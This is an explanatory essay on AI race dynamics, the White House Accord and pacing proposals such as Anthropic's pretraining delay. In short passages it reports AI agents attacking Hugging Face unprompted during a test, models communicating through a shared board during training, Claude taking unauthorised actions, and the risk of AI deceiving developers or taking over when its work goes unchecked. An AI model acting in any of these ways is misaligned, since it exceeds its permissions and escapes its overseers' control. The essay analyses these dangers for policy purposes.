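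The United States responded to the supposed missile gap by building missiles faster. This was expensive and probably encouraged the Soviet Union to build more too, but a preventive war based on the same forecasts would have been far worse.

A similar fear returned in the 1970s as the "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that the idea was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority could be cited to support it. Soviet silence proves little, because a country with such an opportunity would have little reason to reveal it. But Van Evera concludes from a much longer history that real windows are rare, though states often imagine them.

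### Why some attacked and others waited

The clearest difference between these cases is what leaders expected if they let the window close. German generals thought a later war was likely and expected to lose it. Japanese leaders expected their navy to become helpless and the United States to attack. American officials in the early 1950s mostly expected the Soviet Union to match the United States, which they could accept, especially as Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death in 1953. The American officials also expected a war to be extremely destructive, whereas Bethmann Hollweg had hoped for a short one.

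Restraint doesn't always turn out well. In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany, but two years later Germany was spending more than both. Britain and France didn't attack while they were ahead, partly because Hitler kept assuring them that he wanted peace. The Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked, and that Germany had got through "the danger zone" by keeping its opponents guessing.

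This example is famous because a terrible war followed. Windows that closed without a war attract far less attention, so it is hard to say how dangerous windows are in general. If there were 12 comparable windows in the period in which Van Evera counts nine wars, three-quarters of them ended in war, but if there were 200, fewer than one in 20 did. He says collecting the data to find out would be a massive task, so he relies instead on detailed studies of Japan, Nazi Germany and the United States. He chose the first two partly because their windows seemed so large.

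Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* uses a data set of wars since 1648 and finds that the leading powers seldom fought mainly for security and far more often fought for standing (their rank and reputation among other states). This counts against the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the data set covers only wars, so it can't show how often a declining country decided not to fight.

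### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. They argue that if one country tried to build it first, its rivals would be in danger whether or not that country kept control of the system, so the rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could use covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

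They present this as an alternative to a government crash programme, which they expect would typically end in extreme escalation. That could happen even if the United States pulled ahead of China without being sabotaged and kept control of its AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the attraction of mutual deterrence, which would slow both countries down rather than speed them up as a race does. But they doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a well-funded, government-backed project, and they expect better surveillance to make covert sabotage harder. If both methods failed, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

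AI capabilities are also hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellite photographs eventually settled the argument about the missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable the AI inside it is. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

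Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to hesitate before attacking a nuclear power, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. This fits Powell's model, in which the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. Sabotage that destroyed only some computers would also do far less damage than a war, so a much smaller shift could seem to justify it. But the attacker would have to be right that its rival wouldn't respond with something worse.

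## How rivals' fear of losing time makes all of them faster

A company or government that sees a rival gaining on it is more likely to speed up than to attack, and that gives the rival a reason to speed up too. If a window closes when a rival finishes, the closing date can change, because it depends on the rival's plans. The rival bases those plans partly on what it thinks everyone else is doing.

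How much rivals speed each other up depends on how strongly each reacts to the other. Suppose two companies each plan to spend 36 months building a system, and then one cuts its schedule by four months. If each company cuts half a month for every month the other cuts, they settle at about 31 and 33 months. If each cuts nine-tenths of a month, they settle at about 15 and 17. If they match each other month for month, they keep cutting until neither can go any faster.

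The players in the simulated AI race behaved a little like this, choosing Unsafe more often when their rival had just done so. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model in which AI developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of arriving first can make them less careful. But each developer chooses only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. Two models from 2026 cover when companies would stop and how fast they would go.

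### Where a race ends

At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why companies that would all like to stop might keep going.

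In their model, two companies improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A company earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. As long as either company is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

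A company that could ignore its rival's response would continue as long as the percentage gain in profits from progress exceeded the hazard rate, and stop when the two were equal.

The following example isn't from the paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company earns

t_i² / (t_i + t_j)

where t_i is the level of its own technology and t_j is the level of its rival's. Each company gains one level per unit of time, and the hazard is 0.1 per unit of time.

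A lone firm, whose rival's level is zero, earns t_i. At level t its profits grow at a rate of 1/t, so it stops at level 10, where that rate has fallen to 0.1. If a firm is at the same level as its rival and assumes the rival will stay there, its profits would grow at a rate of 3/(2t), because it would also win customers from the rival. It would therefore stop at level 15.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each company can see immediately when the other stops, a race ends between these two points. It can't end before 10, because the last company still going has at least as much to gain from continuing as a lone firm would. It can't go beyond 15, because by then even a company that wrongly treats its rival's behavior as fixed would want to stop. Either company can safely stop then, knowing the other will see it and stop too.

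Between levels 10 and 15, competition pushes the companies further than is good for them. At level 12, a company that advanced alone would see its profits grow at 12.5 per cent, above the 10 per cent hazard. But when both advance, neither gains on the other, and their profits grow at only 8.3 per cent. Both would do better if they stopped together at 10, but if only one stopped there, the other would continue to about 14.

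In this example, a company that would be the first to stop always does better by continuing a little longer, so both continue to 15. The chance of disaster along the way is 78 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they had stopped at 10. A lone firm that cared only about its profits would accept the 63 per cent risk, so competition adds to a risk that was already far too high for everybody else.

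### When companies can't see or trust each other

AI companies can see what their rivals release, but not what they are training. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a case in which a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the company that stopped loses ground, and its rival's progress still exposes it to disaster. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it, and both companies may race until disaster strikes. They could still stop together if each expected the other to, but the model doesn't guarantee that they would.

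Faster news rules out endless racing but creates a different problem, because each company would like to be the second to stop. The second company gains only the progress it makes before it learns that the first has stopped. If it learns this quickly, the gain is small, so neither company holds out for long. On average, the race can then overshoot the upper bound by at most an amount roughly proportional to the delay in detection.

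In one of the paper's numerical examples, disaster would strike after an average of one unit of time if the race continued. Endless racing becomes possible only if detection takes more than 15 units on average. Companies that are sure of each other's good sense can therefore avoid endless racing even with very slow detection, at least when the danger is this extreme.

Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops racing. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop. If trust is moderate, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing is unlikely.

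In the example, with an average delay of two units, trust is low when each company thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and then neither ever will. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when that chance is above about 17 per cent. When it is 50 per cent, two companies that are willing to stop would race forever at most 4 per cent of the time.

These thresholds are low only because the hazard is so high that almost any chance of ending the race is worth taking. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the companies need about 38 per cent trust to escape endless racing. A race can therefore be harder to stop when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme, because a company loses less by continuing to race.

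Faster news about a rival can also make matters worse. Suppose two companies have agreed to stop on a certain date. Each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the sooner that proof would arrive, the less it loses by waiting. In the example, when trust is about 8 per cent, the companies can stop together if news takes longer than 2.3 units on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they never stop. If it takes less than 0.6, a company can risk stopping first. So moving from yearly to quarterly inspections could in principle break an agreement, even if daily inspections would preserve it.

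All these results assume that the danger ends when progress does. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the danger from growing. A company then stops when the growth rate of its profits falls to

λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises as technology improves, and r is the discount rate. Suppose λ′ is 0.01 and r is 5 per cent. With a hazard of 5 per cent, the company stops once its profit growth falls to 10 per cent. With a hazard of 15 per cent, it carries on until profit growth falls to 5 per cent, because a company that will probably lose everything anyway has less to protect. A severe hazard that isn't rising gives it no reason to stop at all.

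The model also treats stopping as permanent, but real companies can resume after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper bound no longer applies if companies can restart. The threat of restarting could push a race further or persuade both companies to stop earlier.

### The value of a month

Companies that won't stop developing AI might still slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A fixed 5 per cent of each company's computing power goes to safety research, and the company chooses how much of the rest to use for making its AI more capable and how much for serving customers.

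The hazard at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a system at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each further step, and S is what safety researchers have learned. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64 per cent.

If the hazard over the whole period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 per cent risk. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. A value of 8.3 per cent means a reduction of 0.083, which would lower a 75 per cent risk to about 73 per cent.

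Whether a company accepts another month of delay depends on whether its rivals delay too. If every company has to follow the same rule, nobody loses ground, and the only cost is that profits arrive later. The rule that is best for the companies as a group keeps adding months until the value of a month has fallen to r, the monthly discount rate. A company that chooses for itself accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

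Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. With Gan's figures, the two thresholds are 0.25 per cent and 8.3 per cent.

If three competing companies all waited a month, the total hazard would fall by 8.3 percentage points. A company that waits alone makes only its own project safer, so the hazard falls by a third of that, or about 2.8 points. The company also loses 0.25 points because its profits arrive later, and another 2.5 because it is less likely to win the market. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three waited, each would get the full 8.3 points of safety and lose only 0.25.

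The table gives Gan's results for different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Computing power used to improve capability | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule for three companies, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
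| Three companies choose separately, but speed doesn't help them win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three companies, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of κ that would make three racing companies go at that speed. The model produces the 69 months and the 6 per cent from those inputs, so none of these figures is a forecast. If the race starts with a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, though the questions aren't about a full-speed takeoff in particular.

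The 69-month figure also assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By the end, each company has nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with, so even 0.06 per cent of it does a lot of research. If chip production grew more slowly, as recent trends suggest it might, such a small share would take longer to do the same research. The version with a maximum delay of 12 months is closer to what a government might try, and it still leaves a 47 per cent risk.

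Each company in this model wants to win the market and ignores most of the danger that its own research creates for the others. If speed no longer helped a company win, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If companies still competed to win but took full account of the danger from their own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. The desire to win therefore seems to matter more when the risk starts at 75 per cent, but when it starts at 25 per cent, the neglected danger matters slightly more on average.

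### What one company's restraint achieves

If one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the level the common rule would set, the other two, still free to choose, cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The overall risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Most of this improvement comes from the restrained company's own project, which is no longer very dangerous. If its rivals hadn't slowed down at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, so its influence on them lowers the risk by only about four more percentage points. The restrained company also gives up much of its chance of winning the market. A voluntary promise of restraint by all three would be unstable because each could gain by breaking it.

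If one company slows down slightly, its rivals might speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down too if the prize for winning is large compared with what each surviving company keeps, and speed up if it is small. With three companies, the response switches when the prize is worth three times what each survivor keeps. Gan's baseline uses exactly that ratio, so a slight slowdown by one company has almost no effect on the others.

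Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about commitments in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models companies dividing limited resources between speed and safety. According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, if one company convincingly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

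Both models therefore allow one company's restraint to spread, and differ mainly on how much. That depends on what companies expect to win, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's November decision to delay training its next model may provide some evidence, if its competitors' schedules ever become public.

Gan finds one other way to reach the pace of the common rule. If every company published all its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer help a company win the market. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would face the full danger it added. In practice, companies publish late and incompletely, which restores some of the advantage of secrecy. Published research would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Anyone who wants to preserve a national lead would consider that a decisive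 objection.

### Racing when winning isn't worth it

A company may keep racing even when it expects a bad result. Suppose two companies each value winning at 100, losing safely at zero and a catastrophe at −100. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each can expect −40. If one drops out, the other takes a little more care and the risk falls to 50 per cent, but the one that left can no longer win and expects −50. Both therefore stay in, although both would prefer that nobody built the system.

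Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the market passes a critical size. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a company will suffer a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This would explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on development, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everybody. It doesn't prove they are sincere, since an established company may also welcome rules that are expensive for newcomers.

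In both models, more competitors make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that when more companies share them, more goes to speed and less to safety. In Gan's model, each extra company is another rival to take the prize from, so a company demands more safety in return for each month of delay. That threshold rises from 5 per cent for two companies to 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four.

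This seems to favour mergers, but a merged company would have more power over customers and governments, which neither result covers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private companies to be more careful. Limits on resources such as computing power have less predictable effects. When there are few competitors, giving each more resources may improve safety, because they can devote more to it.

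### When delay adds danger

An extra month gives researchers more time to learn before AI reaches the next level, but it also adds a month of exposure to the risks of existing systems, so going slower isn't always safer. In Gan's baseline, the first effect lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 percentage points and the second raises it by 2.6, for a net reduction of about 8.3 points (the figures are rounded).

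Delay adds more risk than it removes if the danger comes mostly from time spent at a given level of capability and waiting teaches researchers little. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that criminals steal an existing system and use it to cause a catastrophe, and only the next generation of AI will be able to stop them. If researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime, postponing that generation by a year adds about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.

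When Gan sets the rate of safety learning to zero, an extra month has negative value at every speed, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how much researchers learn by waiting. Gan chose a rate at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is another AI Futures Project judgement, but it was about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it.

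Somewhat slower safety research doesn't justify racing. At three-quarters of Gan's rate, racing companies devote all the computing power they can to capability research and run an 89 per cent risk, while the common rule still reduces it to about 7 per cent. To justify speed on safety grounds, someone has to argue that people would learn almost nothing by waiting, or that nearly all the danger comes from systems that already exist.

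### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't only about systems that far exceed human ability.

The one-page document asks each company for four layers of protection:

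- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

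In December, officials from the administration's AI task force met AI companies and set a deadline for appointing auditors, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gave the deadline as 31 December and said the companies had also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

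The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model each company gains as much from going faster as it did before, and the race doesn't slow. The audits could still make companies put more effort into safety. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The companies would also race harder, raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent and leaving none for customers. A common rule on speed, with the same share used for safety, would cut the risk to 4.1 per cent.

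Audits might also help researchers learn more from the same amount of work. In the model, companies respond to this by speeding up too, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a great achievement for a voluntary agreement, but the accord may not bring about anything close to that, since it doesn't require companies to spend more on safety. Gan's model also leaves out auditors and boards. An auditor who found that a system was deceiving its developers might persuade the board to postpone its release.

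Outside auditors could also help with the difficulties that Fudenberg and Koh describe. A company that promised to slow down could let an auditor check how much computing power it was using for capability research, which would give its rivals less reason to suspect it of cheating. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and if they keep the results private, competitors will still have to guess whether the promise is being kept.

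The accord mentions putting the four layers into law as a possibility. That would make the audits binding, but each company could still choose its own speed. The companies may also find it legally awkward to agree on a speed limit among themselves. Gan notes that even their planned regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

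## What AI safety advocates do when they think little time is left

For AI safety advocates, the window closes when somebody builds AI that people can't control. This deadline is unusual because some of the people facing it, such as those at AI companies, can postpone it by working more slowly. Someone who thinks little time is left may therefore rush to finish safety work or try to gain more time. In 2026, many people at the AI companies began asking for more time.

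### What a month is worth near the end

*Slowing AI*, a series of posts about delaying the technology, gives several reasons why a month in crunch time, the last stretch before someone builds or deploys dangerous AI, could be worth more than a month now. Researchers could study models much like the dangerous one, which is also why Bostrom prefers a late pause. Governments and companies would probably take the danger more seriously. Companies could also put in the extra time and resources needed to make the model safe, known as the "alignment tax", which they can't do before the model exists.

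Ajeya Cotra hopes AI itself can do much of the safety work. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with her, essentially every leading AI company plans to move much of its AI labour from building better models to protecting people from them once AI starts to automate AI research. The plan depends on that move because if AI made safety and capability research both ten times as fast, the dangerous model would arrive ten times sooner, with no more safety research done by then than without the speed-up. But companies would have to divert the labour just when it was most valuable to them, and 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'* warns that competitive pressure at that point could be irresistible.

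People would also have to decide how far to trust the AI's work. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything slows research down, while checking too little could give the AI systems a chance to take over. She now works on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

Other kinds of work become nearly worthless if people leave them until the end. A legislature can't pass a careful law in a fortnight, and two rival governments are unlikely to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors in a few months. Wiblin's summary therefore recommends that people focus on work that inherently takes a long time before crunch time arrives. The field will also be more crowded by then, so each extra person may add less.

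Toby Ord's essay on the timing of labour explains why the best time to work depends on the kind of work. Early researchers can't see what a distant threat will require, which favours waiting. But they can set the direction of a field while it is small, and they can recruit and train others. Someone who spends a year training two researchers gets eight person-years of work from them if dangerous AI is five years away, and none if it is one year away. *Slowing AI* concludes that, roughly speaking, time during crunch time is more valuable than time before it, but that the difference depends on the goal and is hard to estimate even for a particular goal.

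### How the belief changes people's choices

The most common change is probably to drop slow projects. Suppose it takes four years to build a system for inspecting data centres. The system is worth 10 if it is ready before dangerous AI arrives and nothing otherwise, while a quicker project is worth 3 either way. The slow project is better if the chance of having at least four years is above 30 per cent. Someone whose estimate drops from 60 per cent to 20 per cent should switch to the quicker project, even if they are no more willing to take risks than before.

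In early 2025, as many people came to expect advanced AI sooner, some in AI governance began to discount any plan that would take several years, including securing models well enough to stop a powerful state from stealing them. They put more hope in campaigns aimed at the public and in working with whoever was in power in Washington.

Safety advocates who thought little time was left also saw more reason to work at an AI company. Companies may keep their strongest models internal for months, and outsiders can't study models they don't know about. A safety researcher already on staff when the critical period begins may be able to influence what happens, but applying at that point may be too late. But researchers outside the companies can study downloadable models that are only several months behind, and they are freer to publish what they find. Safety researchers inside a company may also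 help it build more powerful models, by making the models more reliable or by making the company look responsible.

A shortage of time can also justify acting on weaker evidence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that failing to stop dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping AI too much. If it would be 100 times as bad, people should stop whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent. If only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent. The argument depends on how bad an unnecessary stop would be. Bostrom would consider it much worse than Grace does, because he counts the people who would die of disease in the meantime.

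Grace also thinks an unnecessary stop wouldn't last very long. She compares people who worry that it would to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She is probably right that people wouldn't forget about such a useful technology, but several countries went decades without ordering a nuclear reactor, so a stop might last much longer than its supporters intend.

The same belief can make drastic measures look reasonable. In the autumn of 2026, safety advocates argued about a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). An AI company that follows it stops development whether or not its rivals do, and an employee who follows it resigns and warns governments and the press. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, mentions a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and did roughly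 this, telling the public that people in the industry privately thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Scott Alexander opposed SURA in a post that started much of the argument. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is for every company and government to agree to a pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together. He also wanted to keep open a third option, which he called plan C. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before a reckless rival caught up.

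Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that plan C is equivalent to the openly nationalistic case for racing, since in both the "good guys" accelerate to gain room to do good later. The two plans end differently, but, as with a national lead, nobody can tell beforehand whether a company will spend its lead on safety, and it would have the most to lose by stopping when the time came to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that advancing AI's capabilities uses up the remaining time.

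### Burnout, bad judgement and longer timelines

People who expect the world to change within two years may stop taking holidays and put off having children. Suppose one researcher works 70 hours a week for two years and then has to stop working altogether, while a colleague works 45 hours a week throughout. The first will have done 56 per cent more work if dangerous AI arrives after two years, but the colleague will have done more if it takes longer than about 3.1 years.

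Some professionals, such as election campaign staff, work like this for a while, but they know the date of the election, whereas crunch time has no announced date. If a month of work during crunch time is worth more than a month now, people have a reason to rest beforehand, because exhausted people will be least useful in the period they were preparing for.

How much the belief that time is short harms advocates' judgement is harder to assess. Laboratory studies of scarcity provide little evidence that deadlines make people overlook warnings, though the Japanese cabinet's meetings in 1941 suggest they can. A safety advocate might support a badly written law because there seems to be no time for a better one, or dismiss an objection because answering it would take a month. Such choices can be right when time really is short, which makes it hard for advocates to notice when they are wrong.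 Advocates can guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence would show that more time remains, and asking someone who doesn't share their belief to look for it.

The third warning is that plans for a short timeline can fail badly if the timeline is long. A student who drops out to do urgent work may lack the training to do better work later, and a foundation that spends everything in two years has nothing left after that. People who plan for short timelines reply, fairly convincingly, that they can usually change course if they are wrong, whereas people who wrongly plan for long timelines get no second chance.

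That answer is most convincing for choices people can reverse. A researcher can move to a longer project in 2029, but a movement that has used up its money and credibility can't easily get them back. The risk is also greater if everybody changes plans at once. Even if people in a field think there is a 70 per cent chance of a short timeline, some of them can keep working on slow projects, and they can accept the forecast and still think their work is worthwhile.

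### From the employees' letter to Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter calling for preparations for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Its 1,386 signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter said that companies could be close to automating AI research, that society might need the option to gain more time, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

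The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Events that summer made the matter more urgent. During a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the investigation that followed revealed that OpenAI's models had had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training.

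On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

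In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. He said this had made progress drastically faster since about the beginning of the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

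Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. He wrote that if pacing delayed critical abilities by even a year or two, and researchers used the time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. This is the standard argument for the value of crunch time, and Amodei concluded from it that crunch time should be longer.

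He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Goertzel reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and that the Trump White House pushed back.

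The White House Accord followed at the end of September, and on 30 November Amodei published a second essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits would be great, and he thought companies could build it safely. But he was convinced that they had to slow down during the most dangerous stage of development. He suggested laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development.

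He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and that no security incident had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

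Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, about 23 per cent of a six-month lead over Chinese models, and about 12 per cent of a 12-month one.

### How six weeks can become two or three days

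The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Anthropic's research and development will continue during the delay, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

A simplified example, which isn't how the group's model works, shows why a six-week delay can lose much less than six weeks of progress. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 7 per cent faster. If it arrives six weeks late, the company works at its old speed for 42 days and loses about three days' worth of progress. It would lose the full six weeks only if everyone stopped working until January.

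Even that loss may be partly temporary, because researchers keep finding better ways to train models during the delay. A run that starts in January can use methods that weren't available in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to delay training itself. The chips reserved for pretraining can also do other work in the meantime.

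OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pacing AI by limiting pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures, but pointed out that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. This is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and much of its skill at science and programming comes from it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would be useful but less so than other kinds of pacing, partly because companies could game it.

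Rivals can shorten the delay further. If Anthropic was on course to build a dangerous system two weeks before OpenAI, a six-week delay at Anthropic alone would postpone the first such system by at most two weeks.

Amodei's other measure may have a larger effect than the one-time delay of six weeks, because it applies to every new model and its effects add up. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares the estimates.

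| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
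| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the similar results are not independent. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain. But the estimates agree that even the longer wait would gain only a few months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

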